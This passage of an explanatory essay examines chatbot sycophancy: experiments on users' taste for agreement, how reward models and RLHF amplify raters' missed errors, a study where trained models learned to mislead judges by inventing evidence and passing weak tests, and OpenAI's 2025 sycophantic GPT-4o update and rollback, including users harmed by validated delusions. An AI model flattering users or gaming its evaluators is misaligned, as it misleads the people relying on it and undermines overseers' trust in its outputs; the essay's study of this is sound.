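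The subject matter also differed. People describing a quarrel with a friend have their self-image at stake, so being told they were wrong hurts. Someone who decided thirty seconds ago to lean towards a larger investment has little reason to defend that choice, and may lose money by sticking to it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects in matters closer to people's identity. Their participants were more keen to consult a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones, which suggests that they mostly wanted information. Anthropic found that Claude was especially sycophantic in conversations about relationships, which also suggests that personal conflicts are different.

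Another possible explanation is how the researchers measured demand. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return, and the answer had no consequences. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made a choice that could take effect, but the researchers carried it out for only 1% of them, and it affected a single short conversation. Choosing a different chatbot also meant changing both the instructions and the underlying model, so participants who disliked GPT-4o had a reason to switch regardless of what they thought of its flattery.

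The incentive can't explain why the two studies found opposite results. Conlon and Schwardmann also collected ratings of usefulness and enjoyment that had no consequences, much like the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, these ratings fell too, and more clearly than the choices did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven conversations with a mixture of chatbots, while participants in the live-chat experiment used only one model, as most real users do on most days. This difference may matter more, because flattery is easier to notice when people can compare it with less flattering answers.

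### A preferred level of agreement

All three sets of results fit the idea that people like an answer more as it becomes more agreeable, up to a point, and less beyond that. Economists call this point a bliss point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to it.

Suppose that one can score a chatbot's agreement, $a$, from 0 to 10, and that a user's liking for it, $L$, is highest at 6:

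$$L(a) = 5 - 0.1\,(a-6)^2$$

A chatbot that condemns everything the user does, at $a = 1$, scores 2.5 for liking. An ordinary one, at $a = 6$, scores 5, and an extremely agreeable one, at $a = 8$, scores 4.6. An experimenter who compares the first two will report that people strongly prefer agreement, while one who compares the last two will report that people mildly dislike it. Hall and Hart's result also fits, since liking changes very little near the peak and a default chatbot would score about the same as a somewhat more validating one.

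These numbers are invented. Nobody has yet measured the curve, which would take an experiment with many levels of agreement on the same topic. The fall at high levels of agreement may also have another cause: the More Sycophantic chatbot raised fewer opposing considerations, so people may have found it less useful because it told them less, rather than because they minded its agreement. If so, a chatbot that flattered people more but gave them just as much information might be more popular than either of Conlon and Schwardmann's. The peak, if there is one, probably also varies between people and topics, and may come at a higher level of agreement for a broken friendship than for a tax bill.

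The experiments make it reasonable to believe that people discussing their own conduct prefer approval to criticism, and that ordinary chatbots already agree about as much as most people like. They don't show whether anyone would knowingly choose a less accurate answer because it agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues revealed the manipulation only after people had given their ratings, and Conlon and Schwardmann didn't tell participants which chatbot was sycophantic. Neither team pointed out the unwarranted agreement and let people choose again.

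People also gave their ratings and choices within minutes of a conversation, when someone whose impulsive and reflective preferences conflict may still be enjoying the approval. This was long before anyone could find out how skipping an apology had hurt them. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update at least recorded what people did in ordinary use, but they also ended before most harm of this kind could appear.

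If liking peaks at some level of agreement and current models are near it, users are unlikely to push companies towards much more agreement, but they won't push them towards less either. Companies could still choose to reduce agreement a little. In the example, lowering it from 6 to 5 reduces liking only from 5 to 4.9, so a company could make its chatbot noticeably more willing to disagree with little loss of liking. Going as far as Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot would probably reduce liking much more.

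## What raters can detect and what a reward model learns

A rater who votes for the more agreeable of two answers may prefer agreement, or may have missed that the answer was wrong. Companies train reward models on these votes, which look the same whether or not the rater noticed the error.

### From votes to scores

Engineers usually turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number, called its reward. The probability that people choose answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

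$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%.

Engineers have the votes and need to find the rewards, so they choose the rewards that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with B, and let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$. The average log-probability of the votes is

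$$p \ln \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The slope of this expression is $p - \sigma(\Delta)$, so it peaks where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. Solving for the difference in rewards gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The only input is the share of votes. Whether A is true matters only if it changes how people vote.

Consider an invented example in which A is accurate and plain, while B is polished and contains an error. Raters who notice the error choose A 90% of the time. Raters who miss it choose A 35% of the time, because B reads better. If a fraction $d$ of raters notice, A's share of the votes is

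$$p = 0.9d + 0.35(1-d) = 0.35 + 0.55d$$

A wins a majority only if $d$ is above $0.15/0.55$, or about 27%.

| Raters who notice the error | Votes for the accurate answer | Its lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 27% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 62.5% | +0.51 |
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 |

When 20% of raters notice the error, the reward model scores the false answer higher, even though nearly all of those raters vote against it. Hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 46% rate at which they choose the accurate answer. Taking a majority vote among five of them would lower that rate to about 43%.

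A reward model scores answers that nobody has voted on, so what it learns from one comparison affects how it scores other answers. If raters prefer polished answers in thousands of comparisons, the model will tend to give polished answers high scores everywhere. It can also learn to penalise errors, but only those it can recognise, and it may miss an invented date because it looks much like a real one.

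### How training amplifies a small bias

A reward gap of 0.16 sounds harmless. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to such a gap when engineers train a chatbot against the reward. Such training typically also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised case, the result is to multiply the original probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its reward:

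$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ represents how strongly training optimises for reward. With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{\beta(r_B - r_A)}$. At 20% detection, raters favour the false answer, B, by only 54 votes to 46, so this factor is $(54/46)^\beta$. A chatbot that originally gave the false answer 30% of the time will give it 33% of the time after training if $\beta$ is 1, 68% if $\beta$ is 10 and 91% if $\beta$ is 20.

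Some systems instead have the chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The size of the reward gap then makes no difference. If the chatbot writes four answers, each with a 30% chance of being the false one, the system keeps the false one whenever it appears at least once, which happens 76% of the time ($1 - 0.7^4$).

The same optimisation pressure can also favour the truth. At 50% detection, training with $\beta = 5$ would cut the false answer from 30% to about 3%. Optimisation amplifies whatever the votes favoured, so the result depends heavily on whether the raters' detection rate is above or below 27%.

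Real questions have many possible answers, so the theory averages the log-odds of raters' preferences across pairs of answers instead of counting which side wins more pairs. One error that raters almost always catch can therefore outweigh several that they narrowly miss. If a chatbot almost never gives the false answer, training also has little to amplify.

To measure how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction, Shapira and his co-authors took factual questions and added a false belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Selecting the highest-scoring answer made the chatbot more sycophantic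 on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. A company that optimised hard against these reward models would therefore make its chatbot worse on a large minority of questions.

Biased votes are only one source of sycophancy, and they may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After instruction fine-tuning, and before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training.

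Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) partly disagree. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they found that models which have only been pretrained rarely drop a correct answer when the user objects, but that every model with further training does. Yang, Zehr and their co-authors often saw this behaviour in pretrained models. Such models are poor at conversation, so the result may depend on how researchers set one up. Neither study rules out the votes as a cause, because companies' own reward models and training pressure may differ from those behind open models. But a company that fixed only its preference data would probably still have a sycophantic chatbot.

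### How many errors do raters catch?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of which kinds of answers raters prefer. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then tested which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured more truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can enlarge small biases like these.

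*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on replies to 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong did much better, but they still scored lower than the persuasive reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Both kinds of correction were true, so the difference between them came from how convincing they were. Human crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the explained corrections to the persuasive replies but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

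This was a deliberately tough test, since the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the most persuasive of 4,096. They also tested how much a flawed scorer matters by selecting the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies selected using the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% using an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies highest.

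A confident tone makes errors harder to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told chatbots to answer in different tones and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. They carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone the chatbot was told to use | Answers that crowdworkers marked as false | Answers that the researchers marked as false |
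|---|---|---|
| None specified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors and drew the fewest complaints. If every answer the crowdworkers marked was false, they caught about 57% of the false answers in the cautious tone, 21% of those with no specified tone and 9% of those in the authoritative tone. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked only part of the material and the crowd figures combine several people's judgments. Still, the last two are below the 27% that the accurate answer needed in the invented example.

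The crowdworkers were attentive enough to give lower ratings more than 97% of the time when Hosking and his co-authors slipped in answers to the wrong question. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers and look for seven kinds of error. A rater who spent ten minutes on every pair would have earned £3.60 an hour.

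Raters can also get worse at detecting errors as a model trains. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People judged the models' output before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

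Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% afterwards when the reward model had learned from people who judged this kind of task without a time limit. The share rose from 46.7% to 70.2% when the reward model was based on general public votes.

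The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for instance by quoting selectively or inventing evidence. Their programs passed the simple tests that judges tended to write but failed more thorough ones. Although no one had told the models to mislead anybody, answers that passed a quick check earned more reward, so training made them more common.

This is good evidence that people want accuracy but can't recognise it. The judges had a financial reason to find the right answer and no reason to enjoy a wrong one about somebody else's passage. The result also means that engineers can't measure detection once and assume it will last. In the invented example, raters might begin by detecting 50% of errors, a rate at which their ratings clearly favour the truth, and drop below 27% as the chatbot learned to write errors that they overlook.

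People also miss errors in newer models' answers. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 100 factual questions twice, in several sentences each time. They planted one to three errors in one answer of each pair, changing only names, dates, numbers and similar facts. In one pair, for example, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys in one answer and eight in the other.

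Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie on average. When they did choose, they picked the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time, so they chose correctly in about 63% of all pairs and wrongly in 19%. If they always voted against an answer when they noticed an error in it, and otherwise guessed or called a tie, they noticed an error in about 44% of the pairs.

That is well above 27%, and a reward model trained on these votes would tend to score accurate answers higher. But the two answers came from the same model and had similar styles, so the wrong one had no advantage in polish or confidence. Raters would probably choose the accurate answer less than 76.83% of the time if the wrong one were better written.

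*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a smaller check, in which annotators saw the source material alongside each pair of conversations. They rated 39 of the 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they agreed with an AI judge's correctness scores 72% of the time. Agreement with an AI judge doesn't establish that the annotators were right, and 57 comparisons leave a wide margin of error. The ties also give a reward model no training signal to score the more accurate answer higher.

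### Paid raters and end users

Companies can also collect votes from the people who asked the questions, through thumbs-up buttons for example. These people work under very different conditions from paid raters:

| | Paid rater | End user |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Limited by the task or by the pay | As much as they care to spend |
| Expertise | Depends on whom the company hires | Knows their own situation, but often asks because they don't know the answer |
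| Instructions | Written criteria | Usually none |
| Pay | Often per task, so careful checking lowers hourly earnings | None |
| Personal stake | None in the answer itself | May act on it |
| Learns that an answer was wrong | Rarely | Sometimes, but usually after voting |

Raters will tend to miss errors that depend on facts about the user, errors on specialist topics, and small errors buried in long answers. A user who asks about their own employer's holiday policy may spot a mistake that no rater could. A programmer who runs code written by a chatbot finds out within seconds if it crashes, while a rater who only reads the code may not notice the problem.

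End users are more likely than independent raters to miss errors that they already believe. Someone who thinks that vitamin C cures colds will see nothing wrong with a chatbot that agrees, but an independent rater might not share the belief. Shapira and his co-authors conjecture, but did not test, that reward models trained on votes from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than those trained on votes from independent raters. The experiments on personal conflicts make this plausible, because participants rated a chatbot higher for taking their side, and an independent rater would not be a party to the conflict.

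Users also miss errors that cause harm only later or only to some people. A wrong answer about a pension may take 20 years to cause trouble, and leaving out a side effect of a medicine matters only to someone who gets it. Users with a stake in the answer have a reason to check it, but they may still not know what to look for.

When they vote, people in both groups usually don't know what the answer led to. *RLHS* (2025) identifies this as a cause of bad training. People who rate an answer immediately are rating their expectations, and the chatbot can raise those expectations without improving the outcome. *RLHS* proposes simulating what would happen next and showing it to people before they rate. In its theoretical analysis, hindsight generally reduces the problem. But the simulation has to get the consequences right, which is difficult for exactly the questions where the chatbot's own knowledge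 is wrong.

### What better labels cost

Expert raters could catch more errors, and a company may not need them for every comparison. Suppose experts would notice the error in the invented example 80% of the time and ordinary raters 20%. Sending 12% of the comparisons to experts would raise the average detection rate to about 27%, enough for the accurate answer to break even. Sending half would raise it to 50%.

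But experts are expensive, and they take shortcuts too. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal work by Claude Opus 4.6, which had been instructed to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version for each of 30 tasks. The lawyers sometimes compared two versions and sometimes scored one at a time against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Other legal experts had written the rubrics, which included deductions for hallucinations.

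Direct comparisons favoured the version that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores. They were also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per pair, while scoring a single version with a rubric took 4.73 minutes. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, so a typical comparison costs $4 to $32, and scoring two versions with a rubric costs about $20 to $158. The whole exercise used time worth about $48,500.

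Length may explain much of direct comparison's clear lead over the rubrics, because the better versions tended to be longer. When the researchers rewrote the weaker version to make it the longer one, they estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Removing that part would leave direct comparisons at roughly 56%, close to the rubrics. This adjustment may be too large, because thorough legal work often has to be longer, and length could have influenced the rubric scores as well.

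The three versions differed in depth, precision and judgment, but the researchers planted no factual errors in them, so the experiment is weak evidence about which method catches more mistakes. A rubric records why an answer lost points, so engineers can tell whether it was marked down for a false statement or for dull writing. Hosking and his co-authors found that when people checked for specific errors first, their overall ratings tracked those errors more closely. A short rubric about facts, followed by a direct comparison, might combine the strengths of both methods, though it would take longer than a comparison alone.

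Ordinary people can do better when checking facts is their only task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that non-experts who searched for evidence and judged whether public statements were true often agreed with professional fact-checkers, and that combining their judgments improved the results. Checking one statement is much easier than checking every claim in a long answer. A company could split answers into single claims and pay people to check each one, but an answer with 20 claims would need 20 checks, or 60 if three people checked each claim.

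Software can do some of this work. Findeis and his co-authors built a tool that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each and passes the results to an AI judge. On the pairs with planted errors, the tool raised the accuracy of GPT-4o with a simple prompt from 63% to 81%. A more detailed prompt reached 78% without searching, and adding the tool to that prompt gained only 2 more points.

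Tools helped more where a computer could test the answer. Without tools, AI judges preferred the correct program in only 26–42% of difficult coding pairs, which is below chance. Running the code raised this above 70%. Tools gave mixed results on hard mathematics problems and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple coding tasks. They also add cost and complexity, since each answer may need many searches or test runs.

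Raters cannot use a web search to check a claim about the user's own life, and even experts cannot see what happens after the user acts on the answer. A company could ask users for a second rating a week or a month later. That would cost little per question, but it would delay training, and the users who replied might not be typical of those who received wrong answers.

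## Thumbs, return visits and A/B tests

A company that updates its chatbot every few months can't easily wait for users to find out whether each answer was right. It usually relies on signals that arrive within seconds or days, often before users know.

OpenAI did not always pay close attention to return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) trace the change in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to count how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important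 measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson said return visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

That reasoning has some force. Coming back costs a user time, and a company can count return visits for everyone, including people who never rate an answer. But each metric records only one kind of event, so each misses errors in its own way:

| Metric | What it records | Whom it leaves out | When an error would show |
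|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A click on one answer | Everyone who doesn't click | At once if the user spots it, otherwise almost never |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers a user picks | Users who skip the question | At once if the user spots it, otherwise never |
| Daily return rate | Whether a user comes back the next day | People who quit before the count began | After the user discovers the error, and only if they then stay away |
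| Messages or time spent | Each message or minute | Nobody who is still using the product | At once, but often as an increase, because the user stays to fix the mistake |
| Subscription renewals | A payment | Everyone on the free version | At the next payment, up to a year later |

An A/B test can miss even a large rise in errors. Suppose a company gives 100,000 people its current chatbot and another 100,000 a new version, and checks who is still using it a week later. About half of the people with the current version are. The new version gives a seriously wrong answer to 4% of its users, compared with 2% for the current version. A quarter of the people affected find out within the week, and a fifth of those who find out stop using the chatbot because of it.

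The extra errors therefore lower the return rate by 0.1 percentage points ($2\% \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac15$). Two groups of this size typically differ by about 0.2 points by chance, so the company would not notice that serious errors had doubled. It would need around two million people in each group to distinguish a 0.1-point difference from chance. If the new version is also more flattering, and this brings back one extra person in every 100, the test will show a convincing gain of about 0.9 points.

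### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers according to test scores gives them a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

The same thing could happen to an engineering team that divides its effort between making a chatbot accurate ($a$) and making it appealing ($e$). Appeal shows up in return visits, and accuracy mostly doesn't. Suppose that the team takes pride in both, worth 6 for each unit of effort, and that the company adds a bonus of $b$ for each unit of effort on appeal. Effort is also tiring, and working harder on one task makes the other feel more costly. The team chooses $a$ and $e$ to maximise

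$$6a + (6+b)\,e - \tfrac12 a^2 - \tfrac12 e^2 - \tfrac12 ae$$

Setting the slope to zero for each kind of effort gives

$$a = 4 - \tfrac23 b \qquad\qquad e = 4 + \tfrac43 b$$

If users value a unit of accuracy three times as much as a unit of appeal, the bonus has these effects:

| Bonus for appeal ($b$) | Effort on appeal | Effort on accuracy | Value to users ($3a + e$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
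| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Nobody told the team to neglect accuracy, and the team takes as much pride in it as before, but the bonus made working on appeal more attractive. Each increase in the bonus adds two units of appeal for every unit of accuracy it removes. Users are therefore worse off if they value a unit of accuracy more than twice as much as a unit of appeal, and better off if they value it less than that.

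Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do best to offer only a weak bonus, or none, for the task that can be measured. Another option is to give the two tasks to different people, so that the bonus doesn't tempt anyone to neglect the unmeasured one.

Rewarding appeal harms accuracy only when making answers appealing competes with making them accurate. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding appeal also improves accuracy. For example, fixing a fault that makes a chatbot misread questions would improve both.

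The model fits engineers better than it fits the chatbot, which doesn't get tired.

### A precedent from Twitter

Social media companies optimised for engagement long before chatbot companies did. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the results on Twitter (now X) in an audit published in 2025. They asked each participant about the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them and about the latest tweets from accounts they followed, then compared the two sets.

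The algorithm's selection contained more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants said it made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. A company that looked only at the overall average would therefore have missed that engagement was a poor guide to what people wanted on politics, though it was a passable one for most of their feed.

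Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what participants said they wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and hostile, but they may also have reinforced echo chambers, as people's stated preferences can also favour content they agree with. The audit didn't measure accuracy, so it supports only the general point that engagement and stated preferences can diverge on a real product, and do so more on some subjects than on others.

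### How OpenAI approved a sycophantic update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it in under a year. OpenAI usually develops many small training changes, tests them separately and then combines them. The changes in the April update were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

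Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not explain what that signal measured.

Two new reward signals can each seem harmless when tested alone but favour flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while each new signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If engineers add one new signal with a weight of 20%, the frank answer still leads by 0.4 points ($0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2$). The same is true if they add only the other signal. If they add both, the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, and the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points ($0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2$). OpenAI's changes to memory and data may not have been reward signals, but several small changes that favour the same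 kind of answer can add up in a similar way.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified one cause, giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an admission on Reddit that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback. The later post-mortem is more cautious and calls its explanation an early assessment. None of these accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

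OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Engineers produced many candidate versions, and the company kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before users see it, generally looked good. None of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had recently named it as something ChatGPT should avoid and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

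The candidate that stood out in the A/B tests was one employees called HH. Four of them said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A team member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

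OpenAI gave a slightly different account, writing that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed flattery among themselves but reported it as a problem of tone. Either way, managers had to weigh testers' impressions against numbers, and they launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

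OpenAI had roughly followed Holmström and Milgrom's recommendation by making a separate team responsible for the quality that was hard to measure, but that team could not stop a launch. A poor accuracy score would not necessarily have stopped one either, because at the time the company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

### Complaints and the rollback

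OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

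There are at least three plausible reasons why an update that had won its A/B tests provoked such a reaction, and they have different implications for what users want.

The testers may have wanted an honest opinion and mistaken the flattery for one. Each saw only their own conversations, where praise for their idea could look like a fair assessment. Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts similarly called an approving chatbot objective. Once everyone had the update, people could compare notes and see that it praised almost anything.

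Alternatively, most users may have liked HH and a minority didn't. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it. An A/B test gives every participant equal weight, including those who don't care enough to post a complaint. OpenAI's post-mortem gives no figures for return visits or thumbs after the release, so the average user may have been as pleased as the testers.

Users may also tire of flattery. OpenAI's first statement supports this explanation, since the company conceded that it did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". If this explanation is right, a longer test would have shown the return rate falling, but the complaints came too quickly for this to be the only cause.

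Whichever reason mattered most, the preferences the company acted on had changed. It launched HH based on the clicks and visits of a small sample of users, and withdrew it after monitoring everyone's early use and feedback for two days.

OpenAI returned ChatGPT to GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have meant losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Tests measured those gains, but there was no score for sycophancy at the time.

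Few people complained about GG as loudly as they had about HH, but some users came to serious harm that spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. ChatGPT had told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or made one worse. But some of these people returned every day and stayed for hours, which counts as success on an engagement metric.

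OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it does mean a company can't assume that frequent use shows a chatbot is serving someone well.

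Such harm is also too rare to change an average noticeably. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after August 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people in total, but only 70 in a test group of 100,000. If all 70 stopped using the product, the return rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points, and if they used it more, the rate could rise.

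### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had deliberately made less sycophantic. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests, the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. This was a different use of feedback from the one that had gone wrong in April. The default version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on OpenAI's offline test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

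GPT-5 also pushed back more against delusional ideas, and Stanford researchers judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. This was a clear improvement by the standards OpenAI had failed to meet in April.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. After strong protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

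These complaints don't show that people wanted flattery, since warmth is different from agreement. But GPT-4o offered both, so a subscriber who asked for its warmth also got its agreement. OpenAI also had no simple way to tell which one people missed, since someone who misses being told they are brilliant might well call that warmth.

In April, vocal users persuaded OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering, but in August another group persuaded it to restore GPT-4o, a more flattering model. The first group objected to an update that every user was receiving, while the second were paying customers asking for an option that nobody else had to use. Restoring GPT-4o for them was less risky for other users, but it made the model available to the people most attached to it, who may have included some of those it served worst.

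OpenAI then tried to satisfy both groups by separating style from the underlying model. ChatGPT users can now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. Because users make these choices in advance, the choices are better evidence of what people want than a thumbs-up, but they only concern style. Someone who picks "candid" may get more disagreement, but no setting that OpenAI describes lets a user accept slower or less pleasant answers in exchange for fewer errors.

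OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said the newer models now had the personality and customisation users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025, so 0.1% could easily be several hundred thousand people. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so if one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Subscribers also had to select it in place of the default, which people often don't bother to do.

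The retirement of GPT-4o badly upset some of its users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports on people who tried to recreate the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it remained available through the API, the service that lets developers build on OpenAI's models. This time the company went with the majority, who had moved to GPT-5.2, and the minority's strong feelings did not change the outcome.

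### Code orange and code red

In October 2025, while OpenAI was still working on protections for vulnerable users, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and warned that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

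A target like this works much like the bonus for appeal in the multitask model. Staff could reach it by making answers more useful or by making the chatbot harder to leave, and both would count equally. It doesn't follow that they chose the second. OpenAI had more safeguards than in April, and reporters have not described which product changes, if any, the target led to.

On 1 December, Altman followed with a "code red" memo that called for more work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to Newsday, citing The Wall Street Journal. Reliability could mean fewer wrong answers or fewer outages. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that Altman wanted staff to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents, for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore willing to put off a new source of income to improve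 the product, but the memo's stated priorities could have meant either a more accurate chatbot or merely a more engaging one.

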